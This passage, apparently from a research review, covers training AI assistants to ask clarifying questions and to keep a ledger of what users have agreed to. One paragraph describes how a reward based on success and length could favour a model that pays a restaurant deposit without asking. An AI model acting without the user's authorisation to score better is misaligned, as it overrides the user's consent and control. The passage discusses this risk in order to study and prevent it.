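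Later work treats the timing and content of questions as separate skills. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards both, and reports more successful tasks in shorter conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a human study in which training improved results and cut the average number of tokens per round from 5,563 to 2,698. The model's private reasoning became shorter, while its visible replies grew slightly longer. The trained assistant also asked fewer yes/no questions, and people hedged less in their answers.

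Asking more questions does not always make an assistant better. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whether they work out what the user wants and how many turns they take. K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative overall score because it asked too many questions.

These methods train a model to find out what a user wants, which is different from finding out what the user has agreed to. Open questions are good for learning what someone wants, but a yes/no question is often better for getting permission. The rewards could also encourage unauthorised actions. Suppose a simulated user's goal is a table at Lupo with the deposit paid. A model that pays without asking reaches the goal in fewer words than one that asks first, so it would score higher on a reward based on success and length.

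Developers could add a penalty for acting without agreement, like the *a* in the rule for deciding when to ask. Chen and colleagues' matched histories could provide examples, because the right action changes with the user's reply while the proposal and the later request stay the same. Chen and colleagues suggest future work on how agents learn when they have authorisation.

### Errors that remain

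An agent with an accurate record of agreements must still decide whether one covers the current case. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct status of each proposal, DeepSeek's Contextual Selectivity reached only 0.42. Adding instructions on how to act on each status lowered it to 0.33 and had a similar effect on Qwen. Gemini's scores stayed near zero even with the correct statuses. The researchers tested the Grounding Layer only on Qwen and DeepSeek, so it may help less with models that make poor use of statuses.

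Some questions of scope have no clear answer in the record. For example, a user who agrees to video "for calls with Leah only" may or may not mean to include a call with both Leah and Priya. Users also leave limits unstated. Someone who tells an assistant to accept invitations by default may not have considered a wedding abroad. The ledger records only stated limits, so it would show a confirmed arrangement with no restriction.

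Other errors come from the model that writes the record. The Grounding Layer used DeepSeek-Flash without step-by-step reasoning to write its ledger, and models like this often misjudge or overlook users' replies. Qwen was less accurate without the search of the original dialogue, which suggests that the ledger sometimes lacked something important. A mistake in the ledger could do more harm than one in ordinary notes, because the agent is instructed to trust it, and a false standing permission could affect every later request of the same kind.

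Keeping a record up to date is also difficult. In DyadMem, models received the correct existing memories and had to revise them after a new conversation. On average, 84% of the deletions by open models and 78% of those by proprietary models were wrong. A model that made similar errors when updating its record of a dialogue might delete a valid agreement or a restriction the user still expected it to follow.

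Users could catch some of these errors if they could see the record. Each entry in the Grounding Layer's ledger includes the dialogue that supports it. If an assistant displayed "Accept invitations automatically: confirmed" beside the question about grass stains, the user could see that they had never agreed to this and could correct the entry.
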